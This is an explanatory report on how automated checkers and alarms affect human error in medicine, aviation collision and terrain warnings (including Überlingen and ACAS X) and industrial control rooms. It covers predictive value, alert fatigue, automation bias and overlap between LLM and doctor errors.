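# AI assistants that catch or prevent human errors in high-stakes work

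## How an automated checker reduces or adds errors

An automated checker is a system that reviews a person's work, or the situation the person faces, and warns of a likely error or danger. Hospitals use checkers on prescriptions, X-ray images and patients' vital signs. Airliners carry equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft and rising ground, and industrial control rooms have alarm displays. The simplest checkers compare a measurement with a fixed limit. Others use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples. The newest use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, which can read free-text notes and write advice.

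In most of this work a person still makes the decision, so the error rate that matters is that of the person and the checker together. It can't be inferred from the checker's accuracy alone. After reviewing studies of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reached the same view in *Augmentation or erosion?* and recommended measuring doctors' performance directly, with and without the aid.

### Preventing, catching and warning

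Software can reduce errors without warning anybody. A prescribing program whose menu holds only standard doses makes a tenfold overdose hard to order. Such prevention can account for much of a system's benefit. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, credits computerised ordering with a marked fall in prescribing errors, partly because it standardises doses and eliminates bad handwriting. It calls the alerts "only modestly effective at best". A hospital that compares its error rate before and after buying such a system measures the combined effect of prevention and alerts, so it can't credit the whole fall to the alerts.

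A checker catches an error after someone has made it, for example by flagging a doctor's order for the wrong drug before the patient takes it. Each such warning is called an alert. An interruptive alert holds up the user until they acknowledge it, whereas the user can leave a passive alert unopened. A soft stop goes further, letting the user proceed only after confirming or giving a reason, and a hard stop blocks the action. A user who goes ahead despite an alert has overridden it.

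Sometimes the error would be a failure to act rather than a mistaken decision, as when two aircraft converge or a patient's blood pressure gradually falls overnight and nobody has noticed. An alert helps by giving people more time to respond. This benefit is harder to measure than that of catching a prescription error, because a nurse might have noticed the falling pressure ten minutes later anyway.

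### Why most alerts from a good checker can be false

Two numbers describe how well a checker separates bad cases from sound ones: sensitivity, the share of real errors or dangers it flags, and specificity, the share of sound cases it leaves unflagged. A doctor looking at an alert needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. Altman and Bland (1994) point out in *Diagnostic tests 2* that sensitivity and specificity do not give the doctor this number, because both start from the patient's true state, while the doctor has to start from the test result.

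Suppose doctors enter 10,000 medication orders and 1% of them, 100 orders, are wrong. A checker with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90 of the wrong orders and misses 10. Its specificity is 95%, so it also flags 5% of the 9,900 correct orders, which adds 495 false alerts. The doctors see 585 alerts and 90 of them are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 15%. Of the 9,415 orders the checker doesn't flag, only 10 are wrong, so the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged orders that are correct, is 99.9%.

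The share of alerts that are correct is low mostly because errors are rare. If 10% of orders were wrong, the same checker would produce 900 correct alerts and 450 false ones, so two alerts in three would be right. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, statisticians generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, while the predictive values change with how common the condition is. The share of false alerts therefore rises as staff make fewer errors, and a hospital cannot use a vendor's positive predictive value from a site with a different error rate.

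People find this hard to see. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that comes back positive in about 86% of men who have the disease. The 585 alerts illustrate why this doesn't mean that a man who tests positive almost certainly has cancer, even though it seems to.

A designer can buy a higher positive predictive value by making the checker demand stronger evidence before it alerts, at the price of more missed errors. In the prescribing example, half the alerts would be right if specificity rose to 99.1% with sensitivity unchanged, but a stricter threshold would lower sensitivity too. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions from noisy evidence that dates from the 1940s, gives the best place for the threshold. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal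 benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, state it in this form:

β* = U × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of cases that are wrong, and U is the harm of a false alert divided by the harm of a missed error. β* is how many times likelier the evidence must be in a wrong case than in a sound one before an alert is worth giving. With p at 1%, β* is 99 times U. If a missed overdose does 99 times as much harm as a needless alert, β* is 1, and the checker should alert whenever the evidence favours an error even slightly. Sound reasoning about each alert on its own can therefore produce many false alerts. That reasoning leaves out how earlier false alerts affect the way the doctor reads the next one.

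### The errors that remain

Simple counting gives the error rate that remains once a person works with a checker. Let e be the share of decisions that the person would get wrong before any alert. The checker flags a share s of those errors (its sensitivity), and the person corrects a share a of the flagged ones (the response rate). A fraction s·a of the errors disappears, and e(1 − s·a) remains. The checker can also do damage. Among the 1 − e decisions that were right, it wrongly flags a share f, which equals one minus the specificity, and a share h of those false alerts leads the person to change a right decision into a wrong one. Adding the two parts gives the remaining error rate R:

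R = e(1 − s·a) + (1 − e)·f·h

In this example, a person errs in 10% of decisions and uses a checker with s = 0.8 and f = 0.1. If the person corrects half of the flagged errors, and one false alert in twenty leads them to change a right decision to a wrong one, R is 6.0% (uncorrected errors) plus 0.45% (new errors), or about 6.5%. That is roughly a third fewer errors than without the checker. The table below keeps the same checker and changes only the person's behaviour. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

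| How the person works | e | a | h | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a checker | 10% | – | – | 10% |
| As carefully as before, heeding half the correct alerts | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| Skipping past nearly all alerts | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9.3% |
| Less carefully, because the checker is there | 16% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Obeying every alert | 10% | 1 | 1 | 11% |

The row for less careful work matters most for the cases in this report. If a person who knows the checker is running lets their initial error rate rise from 10% to 16%, the whole benefit is lost, even though the checker performs as well as before and corrected errors still appear steadily in the log. Blindly obeying the checker is even worse, because the pair then has the checker's error rate, which in this example is higher than the person's.

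Developers can also use the formula to compare improvements. Raising sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.95 would lower R from 6.5% to 5.7%, while raising the response rate from 0.5 to 0.8 with the original checker would lower it to about 4%. A developer who works only on the model may therefore miss the larger reduction.

If e is unchanged, the checker reduces errors overall only while h divided by a is below the ratio of correct alerts to false ones, which depends on the positive predictive value. In the prescribing example, that ratio is 90 to 495, or 0.18. If doctors act on half of the correct alerts, they fix 45 errors, but introducing errors into one in eleven of the falsely flagged orders would create 45 new ones.

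This arithmetic gives a trivial error the same weight as a fatal one. It leaves out the chance that a pharmacist or nurse would catch the mistake later, and the time users spend on alerts. Meyer and Kuchar also leave workload out of their calculations, and they point out that an aid may add to the user's tasks or spare the user some searching. The formula treats its five quantities as independent, but in practice e, a and h all depend on how the checker has behaved in the past weeks. Long use may even cause skill loss, a decline in unaided performance after a period of working with the aid, which would change e on days when the checker is off.

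### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts when many are false, trivial or repeated. The formula represents it as a lower value of a. PSNet's primer attributes it to the number of alerts, and says the problem is worse because most alerts from hospital systems have no clinical consequence, so staff learn to ignore them and then ignore critical ones too. The primer cites one academic hospital where the monitors at 66 intensive-care beds generated more than 2 million alerts in a month.

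Alarm fatigue is a familiar idea, but it is poorly measured. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications on it and found that many did not fully define it. Questionnaires in which staff rate their own fatigue were the most common instrument, and far fewer studies observed how staff responded to alarms. The review describes a "crying wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms reduce staff's trust until they ignore a real one.

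Many hospitals fall back on the override rate because their software records it automatically, but an override is weak evidence of fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists other reasons for overriding an alert, including duplicate messages, known exceptions and justified clinical decisions. In the prescribing example, a doctor with perfect judgement would heed all 90 correct alerts and dismiss all 495 false ones, for an override rate of 85%. Doctors do override most medication alerts, but to tell good judgement from inattention, someone has to check which of the overridden alerts were correct.

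Automation bias is a tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses an older definition from psychology, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a prescriber might rely on the system's alerts instead of checking the patient's chart.

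*Automation*, Skitka's report on research for the US space agency NASA, distinguishes two kinds of mistake that the bias produces. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite other evidence against it. Skitka's group found both in flight-simulation tasks, and later trials have induced commission errors in doctors by deliberately giving them wrong AI advice. Commission errors raise h in the formula. Omission errors raise e among the cases the checker has missed, where a higher e does the most harm.

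In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue persuasively that laziness does not explain all the errors people make when using a checker. Sorting through false prompts takes time and concentration, so a user may cut short the search for other problems even without trusting the checker at all. Another user may start to hold back on borderline cases, waiting for a prompt before acting on a moderately suspicious sign that they would have acted on to be safe when working alone. Their own study of computer prompts in breast screening found that the prompts increased some readers' errors on some cases, and that this could happen even among users who said they mistrusted the tool. If these accounts are right, telling staff to be more vigilant will fix only part of the problem.

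### Compliance and reliance

Trusting a checker means one thing when it gives an alert and another when it stays silent. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the system warns, from reliance, which is refraining from action or precaution when it does not. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have used this distinction since. Alberdi and colleagues connect it to the two types of error Skitka describes, with undue compliance leading to errors of commission and undue reliance to errors of omission.

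A perfectly rational user's compliance would depend only on the positive predictive value, and their reliance only on the negative predictive value, so the two would be independent. The doctors in the prescribing example would treat each alert with some scepticism, because 15% of alerts are correct, and would take considerable comfort from the absence of an alert, which is correct 99.9% of the time.

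False alarms can make users distrust a checker even when it reports no problem. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students look at blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and decide whether a 3 was among them, a stand-in for scanning luggage. In the aided rounds, a light came on before each picture, red for "threat" or green for "no threat". The researchers varied how often each colour was right. Changing the green light's accuracy had no effect on how the students responded to red. But when the red light was right only 75% of the time, the students gave no weight to the green one, although it was right 90% of the time.

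*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), a fuller report of this work, found the same asymmetry in response times but not in the students' stated confidence. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people a collision-avoidance aid for drones and made its misses and false alarms equally noticeable. People complied more with an aid prone to misses and relied more on one prone to false alarms. Misses therefore hurt reliance more than false alarms did, which complicates the earlier finding and is closer to what Meyer's rational analysis predicts. How much false alarms also reduce reliance probably depends on the task.

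When a checker raises few false alarms, users are more likely to act on its warnings (compliance), as designers intend. In some cases, they also become more likely to assume that all is well when it is silent (reliance). They may then be less attentive than users of a worse checker, and so less likely to notice the few errors it misses. Asking users how much they trust the checker is not a reliable way to detect this. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) report that some people profess high trust in an automated system but choose to work manually, while others profess low trust but rely on it heavily when they are busy. They recommend studying observed behaviour instead.

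In the digit experiment, students with the more accurate lights did better than they had unaided, but worse than if they had simply copied the lights. Psychologists score such tasks with d′ ("d-prime"), which is 0 for pure guessing. When half the cases are targets, a d′ of 1 corresponds to being right about 69% of the time, and a d′ of 3 to about 93%. The groups with the more accurate lights scored 0.88 and 1.18 in the unaided rounds, and 2.05 and 2.39 with the lights. Copying the lights without looking at the pictures would have scored 3.03. Meyer and Kuchar found the same tendency across several experiments, in which people gave too little weight to good aids and too much to aids that carried no information.

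### When the person and the checker fail on the same cases

Even a user who weighs everything perfectly may gain little. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most that a person can get out of a yes-or-no aid, on the assumption that, for any given true state of affairs, the person's information and the aid's are uncorrelated. With d′ for the human and the aid written as H and A, the best combined score is close to

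√(H² + A² − 0.3·H·A)

When the person and the aid both score 1, together they can reach about 1.3, which raises accuracy from 69% to 74%. If the person scores 1 and the aid scores 0.5, the best possible result is 1.08. If the aid scores 2 instead, it is 2.06. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good, and slight when one is much better. These results are upper limits, because in practice the aid and the user often look at the same data, and correlated information lowers the benefit. Douer and Meyer (2019) note in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that two perfectly correlated sources would be redundant.

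Error overlap is the extent to which the person and the checker fail on the same cases. Because of it, s in the formula for R has to be the checker's sensitivity to the errors this particular person makes, which can be much lower than its sensitivity on a general test set. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are harder for everyone.

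In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals measure how much an LLM's errors overlap with doctors' errors before adopting it as a second check. In their proposed paired-error audit, doctors first record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. Evaluators then run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both sets of answers against an agreed standard. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the doctor wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't show this breakdown. Two models can each be 90% accurate even if one is wrong on the same cases as the doctors and the other is right on the cases the doctors miss.

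Their proposal is conceptual, and the worked example that goes with it is hypothetical. It imagines an audit of 1,000 cases with these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 845 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong | 80 | 15 |

The doctors err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% of cases, or 0.71%. In the audit, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. The model gets 80 of the doctors' 95 errors right, where we would expect 88 from its accuracy of 92.5%. It is still a useful check, but less useful than its accuracy suggests. Commission errors can arise in the 60 cases where only the model is wrong.

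Amoei and colleagues suggest approving a model only if the rate of errors it shares with the doctor is below a limit, such as 1.2 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They suggest a stricter limit for cases where serious harm is possible. The imagined hospital would fail because the confidence interval for its shared error rate, 0.9% to 2.5%, is entirely above the limit. But almost any hospital would fail too. The researchers calculate that a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Someone has to determine the right answer in every case. Few hospitals have the resources to do that, and fewer could repeat it after each update of the model, as the proposal requires.

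An offline audit can also miss what happens when a doctor and a model interact. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which either the doctor or the model answered first. The model's list included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A doctor or model that has seen the other's answer can no longer give an independent second opinion. Amoei and colleagues therefore want doctors to commit to a judgement before seeing the model's answer, and want disagreements to go to another doctor.

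The overlap between the model's errors and the doctors' errors can also grow after adoption, even as the model improves. Suppose an update to the model in the example cuts its errors from 75 per 1,000 cases to 50, and 25 of those 50 fall on cases the doctors also get wrong. The new version would mislead doctors less often, because it would be wrong on only 25 cases they get right, down from 60. But it would also catch only 70 of their mistakes, down from 80.

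## Collision and terrain warnings in aircraft cockpits

US regulators first required ground-proximity warnings in airliners in the 1970s and collision warnings in the early 1990s, so there is a long record of accidents, near misses and redesigns. Most of this equipment uses thresholds and if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand, and it learns nothing from data, so it isn't AI in the current sense. Pilots have still had to cope with false alerts and decide whether to obey a machine when a person tells them something else.

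### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last protection against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. It works independently of ground equipment, so it can catch a controller's error as well as a pilot's. In a 2011 booklet on the system, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, traces its origins to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Manufacturers had built equipment by the early 1970s that worked in staged encounters. But the FAA and the airlines concluded that it would raise too many unnecessary alarms around busy airports, and that crews would stop believing it.

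About once a second, TCAS sends out a radio signal that triggers a reply from the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that identify an aircraft to radar. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the reply usually contains the other aircraft's altitude. After several replies TCAS can work out how fast the gap is closing, and from that an estimate of the time left until the closest approach, called tau:

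τ (seconds) = 3600 × distance (nautical miles) / closing speed (knots)

Two airliners 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a τ of 40 seconds. A similar calculation gives the time until both are at the same height. An aircraft closing very slowly could come dangerously near while τ was still long, so the designers added minimum distances that trigger an alert at any closing speed.

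When both times fall below a threshold, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory gives the pilots time to look for the other aircraft and prepare, but does not instruct them to manoeuvre. If the times keep falling, TCAS issues a resolution advisory with an instruction such as "Climb, climb". Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the thresholds are 40 seconds for a traffic advisory and 25 for a resolution advisory. Above 20,000 feet, they are 48 and 35. They are shorter near the ground, and below about 1,000 feet TCAS gives no resolution advisories. Longer thresholds would protect more airspace around each aircraft but cause more unnecessary alerts.

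TCAS chooses a manoeuvre by projecting both a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot will start to respond within five seconds. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical space, favouring manoeuvres that don't cross the other aircraft's altitude. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that still gives a safe margin, which is between 300 and 700 feet depending on altitude. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

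### Testing and revising the alerts

In the first airline trial, in 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew about 900 hours of passenger service with a prototype whose display the pilots couldn't see, while observers recorded its advisories. Five years later the airline flew another 1,200 hours with the display visible, and the pilots could act on the advisories. Pilots and observers filled in a questionnaire after each one.

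Later revisions dealt largely with how pilots responded. Crews ignored most advisories to reverse direction, for example to climb when they were already descending. The designers therefore changed the first advisory for some common encounters to one that only limits the rate of climb or descent. Another advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. The 2008 version of the standard replaced it with "Level off, level off", although this sometimes requires a stronger manoeuvre than the situation needs.

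The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS would itself cause some near-collisions, for instance when the other aircraft reports a wrong altitude, but that the total would still be less than a tenth of the number without it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) cites simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews followed their advisories.

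Real collisions are too rare for a comparable field test. Katz and colleagues report that jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025 while the collision rate fell by a factor of nearly a hundred, to about one per 650 million flight hours. Radar, training and procedures also improved over those decades, so TCAS accounts for only part of the fall, probably a substantial part, though nobody can say how much.

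### Überlingen and the question of whom to obey

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS issued an instruction to descend.

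The Boeing's pilots followed their TCAS instructions. In the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending. Eight seconds before the collision, their TCAS issued an instruction to climb faster. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), by the German accident investigators, records that the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet near Überlingen and that all 71 people on board died.

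Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision if everyone had followed the same source. The two TCAS units had agreed on opposite directions, and the controller's plan was sensible if the other aircraft stayed level. But the controller had no display of the TCAS advisories, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent only seconds before the impact. The investigators criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, most heavily, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. They also found that the international rules on responding to an advisory were ambiguous, so national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently.

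Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, and once a crew reports that they are responding to one, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions to keep it apart from others. Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded* reprints the FAA's guidance that the controller's responsibility for separation resumes when the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude and course, when the crew reports that the manoeuvre is over, or when the controller has issued alternative instructions. Ground-proximity and wind-shear warnings take priority over TCAS and silence its spoken alerts when active.

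This in effect orders pilots to comply without checking. Three features of the cockpit make that reasonable, although it seems to invite commission errors and would be a poor rule for a prescribing alert.

The crew has about five seconds to respond to an advisory, and at night or in cloud they often have no better evidence to check it against. A needless manoeuvre typically changes the aircraft's altitude by only a few hundred feet. Each aircraft's advisory is based on the other crew following theirs, so the coordination fails if a pilot decides not to comply. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond in effect takes over responsibility for staying clear of the other aircraft.

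The engineers also changed the software. At Überlingen, both aircraft descended together while one disobeyed its advisory, and the existing logic handled this badly. The 2008 version can detect this situation and reverse the advisories, so it depends less on both crews following their advisories.

### Terrain warnings and the Togiak crash

Early ground-proximity warning systems used a radio altimeter, which measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground directly below. A computer sounded a warning if that height shrank too quickly. Because the beam pointed down, the warning could come too late when a steep mountainside lay ahead, and a harmless ridge under a normal approach could also set it off.

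In the mid-1990s manufacturers introduced terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS), which compare the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map of the ground. The map lets the system check the terrain ahead and distinguish a runway from a hillside. The US accident investigation board, NTSB (2018), said these devices "have saved countless lives". This is an experienced investigator's judgement rather than a before-and-after count, but the way the system works makes it credible.

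The map did not end false alerts, because someone still had to choose how close to the ground an aircraft could fly before the system warned the pilot. On 2 October 2016 a Cessna Grand Caravan of the Alaskan airline Hageland Aviation hit a mountain near Togiak, killing all three people on board. According to *Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan*, a presentation to the board (Frantz, 2018), the system began to alert en route when terrain ahead came within 700 feet of the aircraft's altitude, but the rules let small commercial operators fly as low as 500 feet by day in good visibility. A pilot on a legal flight could therefore hear warnings almost constantly.

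Hageland's pilots routinely pressed a switch that inhibited the alerts. The manufacturer's guide advised against this in normal operations, but the airline permitted it and gave no formal guidance on when to switch the alerts back on. The board's simulation of the accident flight showed that the alerts would have been nearly continuous, and investigators concluded that the crew had probably inhibited them. The crew of a second Hageland flight had also inhibited them. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* describes a crash in Juneau in which the alerts were also inhibited, and similar complaints from pilots at other Alaskan operators.

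Alert fatigue at Hageland led pilots to switch off the alerts, not just pay less attention to them. Nuisance alerts made this understandable, but it was dangerous because pilots had to remember to turn the alerts back on. The pilots who most need a warning, those who don't know a mountain is close, have no reason to reach for the switch. The NTSB recommended that regulators change the equipment standard so that alerts do not stay inhibited indefinitely. It had already asked the FAA to find ways to reduce nuisance alerts while keeping effective protection, which would address the reason pilots switched the alerts off.

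### Experiments with an imperfect aid

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied how people monitor instruments with an aid that sometimes fails. In one experiment in Skitka's NASA report, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

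The aid gave no instruction on six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The middle row was calculated by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
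| 12 events on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Overall, students handled five more events per hundred correctly with the aid, gaining about eleven where it was right and losing about six where it failed. On the six events where the aid gave no alert, aided students noticed 59% on average, compared with 97% for unaided students. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and 23% of them followed it every time.

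If the students had kept behaving the same way, the gain would have vanished once the aid failed on about one event in five. That figure depends on which events the aid fails on. Unaided students responded correctly to nearly all of the twelve events on which it failed but only 82% of the others, so the aid apparently failed on events that people found easy. The aid and unaided students rarely made errors on the same events, but students who had the aid lost much of the benefit of this by relying on it.

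Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain this well, since students guessed that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The aid didn't free up any measurable attention either, since aided students followed the moving target no better and found the work just as hard.

A second experiment tested remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The second person in each pair shared the monitoring but also had multiplication problems to do, as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties. Pairs made as many errors as individuals. Neither adding "Verify" to each instruction nor training students that they must check every instruction made a difference. Explaining automation bias to them reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under the ordinary training, but had no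 effect on omission errors.

The students were an imperfect substitute for airline crews because they took part for course credit, had only a few minutes' practice, and risked nothing by being wrong. Their aid also failed far more often than certified cockpit equipment does. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of modern airliners through simulated flights with similar traps, and the pilots made both kinds of error too. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Those who said they felt accountable made fewer errors and checked the automation more often, but the researchers found this link afterwards, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

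The percentages from the student experiments therefore shouldn't be applied to airliners, though the tendency probably carries over. The experiments also resemble engine monitoring more than collision avoidance, because the students had reliable gauges and time to check them. A crew with a resolution advisory often has neither, so it makes sense to train pilots to question engine alerts but obey resolution advisories.

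### ACAS X: computing the rules

TCAS produced more nuisance alerts as air traffic grew, and its hand-written rules had become hard to change because one adjustment could have distant effects on safety and alert rates. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces most of those rules with a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance. RTCA, the US body that sets avionics standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

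The designers describe each encounter by a state s. For vertical manoeuvres this consists of the height difference, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely apart horizontally. They set a very large cost for a collision and smaller costs for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The expected total cost Q of taking action a in state s is then

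Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

C is the immediate penalty, P is the probability that the encounter moves to state s′ next, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The computer fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of collision. The probabilities allow for pilots who respond late and for other aircraft that change course unpredictably. In flight the sensors can't measure the state exactly, so ACAS X averages the penalties over the likely states and chooses the action with the lowest average.

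Katz and colleagues point out that waiting is sometimes the best action. If two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same height, an early "climb" advisory may send one the wrong way, and a slightly later advisory is more likely to be right. Like the ratio U in the threshold formula for a single alert, the relative penalties determine how many unnecessary alerts are worth accepting to avoid a collision. People still have to choose these penalties, and the developers spent 15 months adjusting the logic and rerunning the tests.

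ACAS X falls between hand-written rules and machine learning. Its designers tested it against a model of aircraft behavior built from nine months of US radar tracks, but the finished lookup table doesn't change in flight and is the same in every unit. The developers flew 279 scripted encounters and then ran a nine-month trial in ordinary operations, which led to further changes. In tests, prototypes reversed their own advisories less often than TCAS and sent fewer aircraft through each other's altitude.

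Better logic can't help in situations where the system gives no instructions. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., the first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in the world in nine years. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended, but that the aircraft were too low for it to issue resolution advisories. A version of ACAS X for helicopters is in development.

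### Alerts on the runway

Neither TCAS nor terrain warnings protect an aircraft from colliding with another aircraft or a vehicle on the runway. FAA figures show that the most serious US runway incursions rose 44% in 2025, while the total fell slightly (Ryan, 2026, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*). Serious cases are so few that the increase may be partly chance. But in March 2026, an incursion involving an Air Canada aircraft at New York's LaGuardia airport was fatal.

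At many large airports, surface radar alerts controllers in the tower to a conflict on the runway. The controller then has to understand the alert and radio the pilots, which takes seconds that the crew of an aircraft at takeoff speed may not have. Boeing is developing alerts that would go directly to the crew, according to AeroSillage's *Incursions de piste* (2026). Daleo's *Bipartisan Airport Runway Safety Bill Clears Senate Committee* (2026) reports that a US Senate committee approved a bill in September 2026 to expand surface safety technology and improve the training of airport drivers.

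After an investigation of an incursion at New York's JFK airport, the FAA also recommended in November 2026 that charter and shared-ownership operators have their pilots make callouts when crossing a runway, according to AIN's *FAA Recommends Runway Crossing Callouts for Part 135 and 91K Operators* (2026). Callouts need no equipment and give the other pilot a chance to object before the aircraft moves.

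New cockpit alerts will have to be reliable, because a false one can endanger people on other aircraft. On 20 June 2026, an erroneous warning light slowed an aircraft's takeoff in Boston while a Delta flight had clearance to land. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* (Cooper, 2026), the controller lost track of which aircraft had clearance to take off, and the two planes ended up on a collision course.

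## Alarms and operator aids in industrial control rooms

Operators in a refinery or power station watch screens that summarise thousands of measurements. The control system raises an alarm whenever a measurement crosses a limit that an engineer has set. A single stuck valve can set off dozens of alarms within minutes, whereas a cockpit collision warning gives the pilot one instruction at a time.

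Unlike the alerts in the prescribing example, most of these alarms are true, in that the level really is high or the pressure really is low. The operator can still miss the alarm that matters, because many of the others come from knock-on effects of the same fault. A high positive predictive value for individual alarms doesn't prevent this.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators kept running one of them, the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours later, around 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

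At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, a valve at the outlet of a process vessel stuck shut while liquid kept flowing in. The liquid overflowed through the pressure-relief system into the flare line, where a pipe broke. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, investigated. According to its summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system showed the valve as open, and the screens gave the operators no overview of the process. An overview comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out could have shown that it was filling.

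In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every 2.4 seconds. Spending a minute on each would have taken them more than four and a half hours.

HSE found that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticised poor maintenance, plant changes whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the attempts to keep the unit running. With fewer alarms, the valve would still have been closed, but the operators might have had time to doubt the screen that showed it open.

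Alarm systems usually end up with too many alarms through a series of additions that each seemed reasonable. In older control rooms each alarm needed its own lamp and wiring, whereas an engineer with a digital system can add one by typing in a limit. After an incident, it is easier to argue for adding an alarm than for deleting one. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) describes systems with many more alarms than before, some of them for routine notifications. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators normally dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day. Investigators of one incident there counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift.

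### What qualifies as an alarm

Three documents now guide the design of alarm systems. EEMUA, a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, first published its guide, Publication 191, in 1999. The current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation followed the 1999 guide with a standard, ISA-18.2. The international standard is IEC 62682. Its second edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system, including those from separate safety equipment. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a guide for inspectors, lists the 2015 British version of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice.

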